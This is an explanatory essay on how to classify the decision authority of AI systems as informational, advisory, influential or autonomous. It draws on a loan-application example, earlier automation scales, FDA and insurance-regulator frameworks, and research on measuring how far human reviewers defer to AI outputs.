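# How much authority AI systems have over decisions, and how to classify it honestly

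## The four levels of decision authority

An AI system's decision authority is how far its output settles the outcome of a case, such as a loan application, an insurance claim, a job application or a request for benefits. Organisations that use AI for such cases describe it as informational, advisory, influential or autonomous, and the description often depends on whether an employee signs the result. No single published standard appears to define the four words together, so they form an informal working scale.

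The nearest official counterpart is a classification used by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, in its surveys of insurers' models. Under the NAIC's *AI/ML Field Formatting Instructions*, insurers report each model as "support" (the model provides information and suggests nothing), "augmentation" (the model suggests an answer and a human decides), "automation" (no human intervenes) or "other". A model counts as augmentation whether staff examine its suggestions closely or approve them with little scrutiny. The four-word scale separates these two cases, and most of the difficulty in applying it comes from telling them apart.

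Here, an output is whatever the system produces about a case: a record, a score, a ranking, a recommendation or an instruction to another program. The decision is the outcome that takes effect for the person concerned. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) instead uses "decision" to mean the algorithm's output. That suits a spam filter but is unclear for a loan, where the recommendation and the refusal are separate events. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and can accept, change or reject it. An override is a final decision that differs from the output.

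| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The output presents facts or records and gives no score, ranking or recommendation on the case. |
| Advisory | The output scores or recommends, and a person decides after judging the evidence independently. |
| Influential | A person formally decides, but the output materially shapes the outcome or the options considered. |
| Autonomous | The output takes effect without a person's judgement on that case, even if someone monitors the system. |

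### One loan application at each level

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. Her credit file shows a steady income, two credit cards and an unpaid phone bill from three years ago. She has since paid the bill, but the file does not show it. The bank's model estimates a 14 per cent chance that she will default, and the bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 10 per cent.

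At the informational level, the software only displays the credit file, without suggesting approval or refusal. A loan officer reads it, rings the applicant about the phone bill and makes the decision himself. The missing payment record could still mislead him, so the output can affect the result.

At the advisory level the screen also shows the 14 per cent and the word "refuse", but the officer still works through the file. He asks for payslips and for proof that she paid the bill, forms a view, and weighs the recommendation against it. He may well refuse. His agreement with the output does not make it influential, provided that he could have reached the other answer and looked at the evidence that would have led him to it.

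At the influential level, the officer sees the same screen and has the same right to approve the loan, but he has sixty applications to clear by the evening. He reads "refuse", sees the unpaid bill, takes it as confirmation and signs. Now and then he approves someone against the recommendation, but he usually follows the score. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes a nearly identical case, in which a bank employee decides on a loan from an AI credit assessment, and warns that such a person may "rubber stamp" the result for lack of time, context or skill. Some employees also follow the computer to limit their own responsibility. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated output without checking it adequately.

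At the autonomous level, the software emails the refusal within seconds and no one looks at the application. The decision is still autonomous even if a manager watches a weekly chart of refusal rates and can switch the model off, because no person judged this applicant's case.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on the design of computer systems, defines a "decider" as any mapping from available information to a choice among admissible options. A person, a fixed rule or a neural network can fill the role. The four levels can be stated more exactly using *f* for the credit file and *s* for the score. At the informational level, the officer's choice depends on *f* alone. At the advisory level, he sees both, and a relevant change in *f*, such as proof of the paid bill, can change his choice even if *s* stays at 14 per cent. At the influential level, his choice follows *s* in most cases,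 whatever else the file contains. An output can also be influential by removing options, for instance if the screen never offers a smaller loan. At the autonomous level, software turns *s* into the outcome.

The same paper distinguishes who decides from who may change the decider. The manager who set the 10 per cent limit has the second kind of authority. She influenced thousands of outcomes, including this one, but she did not judge this application, and her control over the rule does not move an automatic refusal to a lower level.

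The definitions depend on the words "independently" and "materially", which have no natural threshold. Even good advice changes some outcomes. An officer who studies the file, hesitates, and lets the score tip the balance is using it as advice, but if the score tips the balance in nearly every file, "advice" is no longer an accurate description. Reasonable people could choose either label for cases between these two, and a careful classifier will acknowledge that.

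### The level belongs to the use

The bank could run the same scoring model in all four arrangements, with the same code, training data and result of 14 per cent, and change only how it uses that result. In the first arrangement, it would show the officer only the records that the model uses and hide the score, as a lender might while testing a new model.

Work on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, also supports separating capability from authority. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability and operating environment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, uses separate scales for an agent's technical capability and its autonomy. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a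 survey of AI in IT operations, gives two examples of how widely capability and authority can differ. A tool that investigates faults becomes more capable when it chooses its own diagnostic queries, but if it can only read data, it gains no authority to change anything. A much simpler controller with no general ability to diagnose faults may be allowed to restart a failed service on its own, using a procedure that staff approved in advance.

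Feng and colleagues describe a level that a designer chooses. In the IT survey, the level depends instead on how the system operated when someone evaluated it, not on what its architecture might permit. In the loan case, a designer can guarantee the autonomous level by removing the officer, or the informational level by removing the score, but cannot guarantee the advisory level, because it depends on what officers do with the recommendation. The observed level therefore has to take precedence over the intended one in classification.

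One system can also hold several levels at once. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe a common arrangement in which AI agents make most routine decisions and people step in for exceptions, high-risk cases and cases that need contextual judgement. They call this "human in the loop", and reserve "AI in the loop" for systems where people remain the primary decision-makers. Many organisations use "human in the loop" more strictly, to mean that a person must act on each case before the output takes effect. Under the looser meaning, a bank could automatically refuse everyone above 30 per cent, send the rest to officers, and truthfully say that it has a human in the loop. The model would be autonomous for applicants above 30 per cent and advisory or influential for the rest, depending on the officers, so a single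 label for the whole system would be wrong about one group or the other.

### Authority, accuracy and severity

A system's level of authority is separate from how good the system is, though people easily confuse the two. If the bank's model sends out refusals that no person has seen, it is autonomous, even if it misjudges very few applicants. Its accuracy is at most a reason to allow that. A system that only displays a credit file is informational, even when the file is full of other people's debts. Accuracy matters when deciding which level a system should have.

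The two interact over time. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that systems can acquire informal authority from their perceived competence, because users who see a system do well in a domain begin to defer to it, whatever the formal structure. A system may therefore move from advisory to influential as its model improves, even if the policy and software stay the same. But authority does not depend on trust alone. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an employer can oblige staff to follow recommendations they distrust, and that staff can trust a system's advice without accepting that it may determine what they do. If an officer thinks poorly of the score but needs two signatures to depart from it, the system is still influential.

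Severity of harm is also separate from decision authority. A film recommendation may take effect without anyone's judgement and matter little, while a surgeon may treat a score as one opinion among several when a life depends on the choice. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), guidance on evidence about drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued as a draft and not for implementation, has companies rate two things independently. "Model influence" is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. "Decision consequence" is the significance of the harm if the answer is wrong, and the company must assess it without regard to how it uses the model. Together they determine the model risk, which the FDA ties to a particular context of use and distinguishes from any risk intrinsic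 to the model.

The draft describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone determines which trial participants stay in hospital for 24 hours after the dose and which go home. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the risk is high. In the second, an AI system inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the fill level. The consequence is again high, because a wrong fill could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also independently measures a sample from each batch before release, so the system's influence is low and the risk is medium.

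In the second case, the AI's level of authority depends on whether the decision being classified concerns the whole batch or a single vial. For the release of a batch, the image system is one source of evidence beside the measured sample. For a vial outside that sample, the AI inspection may be the only check on its fill level. The bank's refusals can likewise be classified as a group or one by one. Auditing one refusal in fifty gives the bank independent evidence about the model in general, but it doesn't help the other forty-nine applicants, whose refusals no person has judged.

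### Formal and effective authority

In the influential version of the loan case, the officer has the right to decide, but the score determines what happens. Economists drew this distinction for human organisations well before current AI systems existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. "Effective authority" is the plainer name for real authority.

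Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who proposes a project. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and a higher *E* costs her more effort. The agent learns it with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she is not, she approves the agent's proposal, because a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse. Her expected payoff is

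*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *B* is the value to her of her preferred project, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and *g*(*E*) is the cost of informing herself. The agent has effective authority with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*, that is, whenever he knows and she does not. Overload and urgency lower *E* and so pass control down to him, while the formal right stays where it was.

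The analogy with software is loose, since a scoring model has no career to advance and makes no effort. But it helps explain why the officer with sixty applications signs the recommendation, which need not be laziness. He has no time to learn the facts, so following the score may be his best option, and telling him that he is free to disagree does not raise *E*.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the argument to language models that support management decisions. A prediction is an input to someone's reasoning, whereas a language model can propose an action and give a plausible rationale for it. Park argues that a system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. He adds that the vendor's training choices limit which recommendations the system will produce, and that customers cannot renegotiate those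 choices. Managers remain responsible for the decisions even though the vendor has partly set the range of options.

The gap between formal and effective authority matters because the level assigned to a system can affect whether the applicant receives notice of an automated refusal, whether she can have a person reconsider it, how much testing the bank must do and who is responsible for a mistake. The legal tests differ between jurisdictions, but where duties depend on the level, organisations have a motive to claim a lower one. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. They see this exclusion as an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop without explaining further.

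A dispute over insurance reporting in the United States shows why these distinctions matter. In late 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) was drafting a questionnaire on insurers' use of AI. The American Council of Life Insurers, a trade body, proposed in its comments on the draft, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), that the inventory exclude algorithmic systems that "do not make autonomous decisions". Under that wording, an insurer could omit a model that settles nearly every claim, as long as an employee signs off. At a meeting the same month, another trade association asked for definitions of "support", "augment" and "automate". According to the minutes, the NAIC working group replied that it was looking for suggestions.

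The wrong person can also be held responsible. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and in practice override or escalate the decision. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control. These conditions are necessary for a system to be advisory but not sufficient, because the loan officer may have all of these powers and never use them.

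The central difficulty with the scale is that the advisory and influential versions of the loan system look identical on an organisation chart. In both, the same model sends its output to the same officer, who has the same right of approval and signs the same form. Charts and policies record formal authority, and they can be wrong about who makes a decision even when only people are involved. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) includes a constructed example of a company whose documented policy names one person as the approver of discounts, while the staff rely on someone else who has no formal authority in the system. Software that follows the documents would comply with policy but miss how the company actually decides.

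Counting overrides also doesn't distinguish an influential system from an advisory one. In an invented example in the spirit of Aghion and Tirole's model, one officer learns enough to form his own view in 20 per cent of cases and disagrees with the recommendation in a tenth of those, so he overrides 2 per cent of all recommendations. A colleague using a better model studies every file and disagrees 2 per cent of the time, so her override rate is the same. His system is influential and hers is advisory, but to tell them apart the bank would have to find out what each officer would have decided without seeing the recommendation.

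## Earlier scales of automation and how consistently people apply them

Engineers were grading how much of a decision a machine takes over long before banks used AI to assess loans. The ancestor of most current scales is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator could move such an arm by hand, or could give the computer a stored task, such as unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, and watch it work. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possibilities from full manual control to full automation in ten levels. In the wording that later research mostly uses, the computer:

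1. offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone;
2. offers a complete set of options;
3. narrows the options to a few;
4. suggests one option;
5. carries out its suggestion if the person approves;
6. gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts;
7. acts, and always informs the person afterwards;
8. acts, and informs the person only if asked;
9. acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to;
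10. decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

At level 4, the loan officer reads "refuse" on his screen and, if he agrees, writes the letter himself. At level 5, he clicks a button and the software sends it. At level 6, the software sends the refusal at five o'clock unless he stops it. If he never opens an application, it stays undecided at level 5 but is refused at level 6. On the four-word scale, a level 6 system is therefore autonomous for every application that nobody examined before the deadline, and advisory or influential for the rest.

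Simmler and Frischknecht shortened the scale to five levels in 2021, and *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance* (Van Rooy, 2024) gives an everyday example of each. A navigation system offers routes and the driver picks one. A thermostat proposes a new temperature and waits for the homeowner to confirm. A spam filter acts unless the user overrides it. A security system locks the doors and then notifies the guards. A survey drone in a remote area works without notifying anyone.

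The spam filter is an awkward fit because most filters move a message to the junk folder before the user sees it, so the user can reverse the result but not veto it. The same is true of applicants who can appeal against an automatic refusal. Van Rooy also places cancer-detection software on the lowest step because doctors keep the final decision, though he reports that such systems can outperform doctors at spotting tumours. Systems on this step can still have a great deal of influence because, as he warns, people may simply take the first option they see.

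### Four functions instead of one ladder

A single scale cannot describe a system that fully automates one part of a task and leaves another entirely manual. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was meant to help designers choose what to automate by judging a design first by its effects on users, including their workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of errors.

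The four versions of the loan system fit on this grid as follows.

| Level | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Software fetches the credit file | Officer | Officer | Officer |
| Advisory | Software fetches the credit file | Software estimates the risk | Software recommends, officer chooses | Officer, or software on his approval |
| Influential | Software fetches the credit file | Software estimates the risk | Software recommends, officer chooses | Officer, or software on his approval |
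| Autonomous | Software fetches the credit file | Software estimates the risk | Software | Software |

The advisory and influential rows are identical, as they are on an organisation chart, because the grid does not measure how hard the officer thinks before choosing. The grid does show that software can fully control which records he sees, even at the informational level.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators at work, agree in a reply to their fellow specialist Kaber that models like this grid may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match real-life observations. If so, an assessor who knows exactly which functions a bank has automated still can't work out how its officers will behave.

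Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) partly accounts for the reviewer. His five levels for software security work adapt the grid's functions of choosing and acting, and run from manual work to full autonomy. At the "advisory" level, the machine's proposal is one input among others, and a person decides and acts. At the next level, the machine may execute an action once a person approves it, but the approval counts only if the reviewer sees the evidence and the uncertainty, and forms a view before seeing the recommendation. Ghanem adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing, regardless of the documented process.

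That last test identifies only reviewers who never disagree with the machine, and it needs a large enough sample. If the machine errs once in five hundred cases, a reviewer who has handled a hundred has probably encountered no errors, so their constant agreement proves little.

### Medical software

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, sorted medical software into four risk categories based on how its output is used and how serious the patient's condition is. Software *informs* clinical management if it gathers information or sets out options without prompting immediate action. It *drives* clinical management if it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, or sorts patients by urgency. It *treats or diagnoses* if someone will use its output to act at once or soon. For a critical condition, software that informs is in category II, software that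 drives is in III, and software that treats or diagnoses is in IV, the highest. For a condition that is not serious, even software that treats or diagnoses is only in category II.

These terms match the four-word scale loosely. Software that lists treatment options "informs" in the regulators' sense, but if it ranks them, it is at least advisory on the four-word scale. "Treats or diagnoses" doesn't mean autonomous, since a doctor may still read the result and decide whether to order the treatment. The regulators' scale has lost some official standing in the United States. According to *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, on JD Supra, the FDA withdrew on 7 January 2026 its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, which had adopted the forum's approach.

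A different test decides whether the FDA regulates a decision support tool at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some of these tools from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains how it interprets the exclusion in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm Cooley reports in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that this revision dates from 6 January 2026 and replaces a 2022 version.

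Software must meet four criteria to fall outside the definition. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must display, analyse or print medical information. It must support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations. Finally, professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Haynes Boone, *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2026).

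The third criterion and the four-word scale treat influence differently. In slides on the guidance, the FDA interprets the criterion as covering software that gives a professional information and options to "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision, provided that the software issues no specific directive and is not meant to replace the professional's judgement. Software that influences a decision can therefore remain outside device regulation, whereas "influential" on the four-word scale marks the point at which the person's independent judgement has become doubtful.

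In its 2026 revision, the FDA relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA will now exercise enforcement discretion when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This means it does not intend to enforce the device rules against the tool, even if the tool is legally a device. On the ten-level ladder, the FDA has become more tolerant of software at level 4, which suggests one option, where it previously insisted on something closer to levels 2 and 3. The FDA has not explained how it will judge that only one option is appropriate, as the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) points out.

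Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that the FDA also now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion, where the agency connects it with automation bias. This makes sense, because a doctor with two minutes to act may be unable to review the basis of a recommendation, however clearly the screen presents it. The guidance covers software in general. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment and that it never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation.

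The fourth criterion comes closer than the ten levels or the forum's scale to capturing the difference between advisory and influential systems. But it concerns only what the maker intends and what the software allows, so a tool may satisfy it even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without ever opening the explanation.

### Scales for AI agents

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete one request, so scales for agents often describe the role left to the user. Feng and colleagues name five such roles, ordered from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Their example is an agent asked to research the use of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for summaries or search terms. A collaborator shares the planning, edits the agent's work freely and can take over a task at any time. A consultant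 can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take control. Approvers and observers leave still more to the agent.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be an AI system. This makes sense for software in which one agent calls another, but it means their levels can't be translated directly to the four-word scale. If an agent asks a second agent to approve every refusal, it has an "approver", but the arrangement is autonomous on the four-word scale because no person has judged any application.

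The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* uses a stricter rule for systems that keep online services running. It grades each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that someone supplies |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, but changes nothing |
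| L3, supervised operator | Prepares an action, or carries it out after explicit approval |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance |

The rule is useful because one automatic action affects a system's classification even if the system also takes many harmless ones. Of 22 systems that use language models, fourteen were at the copilot level under this rule and six were read-only investigators. Only the other two could change the services they looked after, and both worked within tight restrictions.

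The survey also grades the evidence for each system, from an untested concept (E0) to a controlled comparison of outcomes in real operation (E4). A system with a deployment or a user study is graded E3, which shows that people use it but not that it improves results. Neither of the two systems with the power to make changes had reached E4. The evidence for one came from a user study, and the evidence for the other came from interactive test environments.

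This separates use from benefit, but the outcome it concerns is whether a service recovers, and an engineer's decisions could get better or worse without changing the level. All fourteen copilots get the same grade, whether engineers scrutinise their recommendations or follow them by habit. Likewise, at higher levels, an approver who approves every request without reading it counts the same as one who reads them all.

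### Continuous dimensions

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that classification shouldn't start from fixed levels, because a system's authority can drift while its label stays the same, as happened with credit-scoring tools classed as "decision support". They propose tracking every system along three continuous dimensions: decision authority (who makes the decision), process autonomy (how far the system runs without human intervention), and accountability (how responsibility is distributed when something goes wrong).

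Categories would still exist, defined by thresholds on these dimensions, just as body mass index cut-offs of 25 and 30 define "overweight" and "obese" even though height and weight vary continuously. One threshold Engin and Hand suggest is the point at which people can no longer check every output and must rely on samples. The loan officer with sixty applications to clear by evening has probably passed that point, though according to the bank's paperwork he still checks each one.

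They concede that thresholds which move too often would leave organisations unsure of their duties, and compare the problem to a statistical model that reacts to noise. Body mass index works because anyone can measure height and weight, but decision authority has no agreed unit. A bank that reports its model's position on the dimension is therefore still making a judgement, and if it may also move the threshold, it can keep the label it prefers. Until someone can measure the underlying dimension, the argument better supports reclassifying a system after it has been in use than replacing the levels altogether.

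### Do people agree on the label?

A scale is of little use if two people apply it to the same system and get different answers. In *Classifying AI Systems*, Aiken (2021) tested whether people classify AI systems consistently. She did the study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person read short descriptions of real systems and classified them using one of four frameworks. The systems included a missile defence system, a credit-scoring system and a predictor of drug interactions. The participants made 1,831 classifications in total.

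Three frameworks asked only about autonomy and impact, meaning the harm that the system could do. They differed chiefly in their labels for autonomy:

- Framework A used "high", "medium", "low" and "none".
- Framework B used "significant", "some" and "minimal".
- Framework C used "action", "decision" and "perception", according to what the system completes without a person.

Framework D covered nine characteristics, including autonomy, impact, industry and type of data. Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65 per cent of users chose the same level, and accurate if at least 65 per cent chose the level experts had chosen.

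People rated impact more consistently and accurately than autonomy. Under Framework C, the best of the three short frameworks, they classified impact consistently for five of eight systems, but autonomy for only two. The average user matched the experts on 73 per cent of impact ratings and 48 per cent of autonomy ratings. Random guessing among the three labels would have matched about 33 per cent. Under Framework D, users rated autonomy consistently for only one system, the drug-interaction predictor, but 76 per cent chose "medium" when the experts had chosen "low". The credit-scoring system, the one most like the bank's, received no rating that was both accurate and consistent on either autonomy or impact under Frameworks B and C.

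Half of the Framework A arrangement tested the effect of a rubric, a one-page summary of the levels. Users who had it were more consistent and more accurate than those who did not. Without it, the average user classified 43 per cent of characteristics correctly, compared with 60 per cent under Framework C, which came with a rubric. Users also did better with Framework C's descriptive labels than with generic ones, but the size of that effect is uncertain. The comparison with Framework A is confounded by A's longer definitions, extra level and larger set of systems. The comparison with Framework B has fewer confounding differences but is based on only eight systems.

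The experiment has other limits. The participants were members of the public, and Aiken received only eleven replies from government officials, too few to report their results. She treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency because the experts disagreed on some systems. Answers also varied more when a description gave no specific use case. An insurer's compliance officer who knows the system well might therefore do better than these participants but, unlike them, would have reasons to prefer one answer.

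The finding that people struggle to classify autonomy should worry anyone who relies on self-reported levels. An easy remedy is to describe what the system does in plain words and show the definitions to the person classifying it. But even if assessors agreed perfectly, Framework C and most of the other scales would still leave out how far a system's output changes what happens to people. They grade what designers built the system to do and what its owners permit. Framework C's "decision" level, for example, covers any system that produces a prediction or recommendation and needs a person to act on it. The bank's model would belong at that level whether it changed a third of the officers' decisions or none of them.

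## Measuring whether an output is advisory or influential

Whether an output is advisory or influential depends on what the reviewer would have decided without it. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after an AI system recommends refusal, the recommendation changed the decision only if he would otherwise have approved the loan. The bank's records rarely show whether he would have.

To estimate how much a risk score influences judges, a researcher has to compare the decisions they make alone with those they make with the score. The score's accuracy does not measure its influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts and point out that even a very accurate score may have little practical effect if judges routinely disregard it.

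### Removing the person and removing the output

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask what would happen without the person. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and corrective if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. On the ten-level ladder, the line falls between level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto).

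People in corrective roles act at different times. An employee who watches refusals as they happen can still stop one, while a manager who reads the weekly chart can change only later refusals. A manager who sets the 10 per cent limit acts before any case arrives and can revise the limit later.

Baum and Laux's distinction between constitutive and corrective roles separates autonomous systems from the rest more clearly than the phrase "human in the loop" does. But it groups advisory and influential systems together, because a mandatory signature counts as constitutive however routine it is. Their taxonomy also differs from the four-word scale when an officer at level 6 examines an application, agrees with the refusal and lets the deadline pass. In their taxonomy his role is still corrective, because the refusal would have gone out without him. On the four-word scale the case is not autonomous,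 because he has judged it.

### Override rate, switch rate and influence share

Suppose that reviewers record a decision before they see the output and may then change it. An assessor can calculate three rates:

- Override rate = cases where the final decision differs from the output ÷ all reviewed cases
- Switch rate = cases where the reviewer first disagreed and then adopted the output ÷ cases where the reviewer first disagreed
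- Influence share = cases where the outcome differs because the reviewer saw the output ÷ all reviewed cases

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch rate the "switch fraction" and pairs it with an "agreement fraction", which is 100 per cent minus the override rate.

Two invented loan offices with the same override rate show how far the other two rates can differ.

| | Office A | Office B |
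|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewer first disagreed with the output | 200 | 30 |
| Reviewer then switched to the output | 170 | 0 |
| Final decision differed from the output | 30 | 30 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Switch rate | 85% | 0% |
| Influence share | 17% | 0% |

The model's output changed the decision for 170 applicants in office A and for none in office B.

If *d* is the share of cases in which reviewers initially disagree, and *s* is the switch rate, the override rate is *d*(1 − *s*) and the influence share is *d*·*s*. An override rate of 3 per cent is therefore compatible with any influence share from 0 to 97 per cent.

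Office B's switch rate is uncertain because it comes from only 30 disagreements. If the true rate were 10 per cent, a sample of 30 would contain no switches about 4 per cent of the time. Even at a 10 per cent rate, the output would change only about three outcomes in a thousand.

These calculations assume that nobody who first agreed with the output moves away from it. Some evidence supports this. In a preliminary test with ten students, *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) found that none of them changed a decision that the advice had confirmed. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had eight veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of dogs and record their findings before seeing an AI tool's results. They then revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and 65 of those revisions followed an initial disagreement with the tool. The assumption is therefore slightly wrong but close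 enough for most purposes.

The formula *d*·*s* also works only when there are two possible answers. If officers can offer a smaller loan, one who would have approved the full amount may offer the smaller loan after seeing the word "refuse", which changes the outcome but doesn't count as a switch.

### Judgements on a numerical scale

When reviewers give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

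weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If an officer first puts an applicant's risk at 40 out of 100, sees a score of 60 and settles on 55, he has moved three-quarters of the way to the advice, so the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if he keeps his first estimate and 1 if he adopts the advice completely.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the starting point matters because a final answer close to the model's may mean that the model persuaded the person or that the person already thought much the same. An officer who starts at 54 and ends at 55 finishes as close to the model's score of 60 as his colleague, but his weight of advice is only about 0.17.

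The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. An officer who moves from 59 to 62 after seeing 60 has a weight of 3, and one who moves from 59 to 57 has a weight of −2, although neither moved far. Averages can also hide differences between officers. If half the officers ignore the score and half adopt it, the mean weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved halfway to it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this problem by measuring separately how often people change their answer and how far they move when they do.

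A high weight of advice does not always mean a high influence share. Moving a score from 40 to 55 changes the outcome if the bank refuses everyone above 50, but not if it refuses everyone above 70. Near the cutoff, a shift of one point can change the outcome.

### Influence and deference

Office A's 85 per cent switch rate suggests deference, but its reviewers may have had good reasons to switch. Suppose the bank later finds out which answer was right in each of the 200 disagreements.

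| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer first disagreed | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Reviewer switched to the output | 120 (92%) | 50 (71%) | 170 (85%) |
| Reviewer kept the first answer | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The reviewers had the right answer in 70 of these cases before they saw the output and in 140 afterwards, so the output improved their decisions considerably. They also showed some ability to tell good outputs from bad, since they followed right ones more often. But they would have been right in 130 cases if they had followed every output, so their discretion added only ten correct decisions. They also gave up a correct answer of their own in 50 cases.

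Researchers call the ability to follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong "appropriate reliance", but they measure it in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three approaches:

- Ten studies looked mainly at final decisions. They counted accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. This gives a reviewer credit for following good advice even if they would have reached the same answer alone.
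- Ten looked at cases of initial disagreement. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of right outputs that people switch to after making a mistake of their own, and "relative self-reliance" is the share of wrong outputs they resist after starting with the right answer. In office A these are 92 per cent and 29 per cent.
- Two asked whether the technology's pull on people helped or harmed their decisions.

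Replacing one's own wrong answer with the AI's correct one is correct reliance under the second approach but "beneficial over-reliance" under the third. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so typical figures from this research may not apply to experienced loan officers.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. They point to experiments in which people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they relied on the AI too little. Yet under the usual definition, most of their losses came from accepting bad advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

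Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is the switch rate. They separate two kinds of loss, one from following the AI too often or too rarely, and one from following it in the wrong cases. Office A's reviewers switched 170 times. If they had made the same number of switches but in the best possible cases, they would have followed all 130 right outputs and ended with 160 correct answers instead of 140. The difference of 20 is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. Nobody could avoid all of this loss, because the file does not always show which answer is right. Guo and colleagues allow for this by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

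Explanations can make an output more influential without helping people tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but found no sign that they helped people make this distinction. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a clearer trade-off. People who saw explanations based on examples switched to right advice more often than those who saw explanations based on the model's input features, but they resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation.

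### Effect on outcomes or independent judgement

An assessor can call an output influential because it changes many outcomes, or because the reviewer has stopped judging independently. The two criteria often, but not always, give the same classification.

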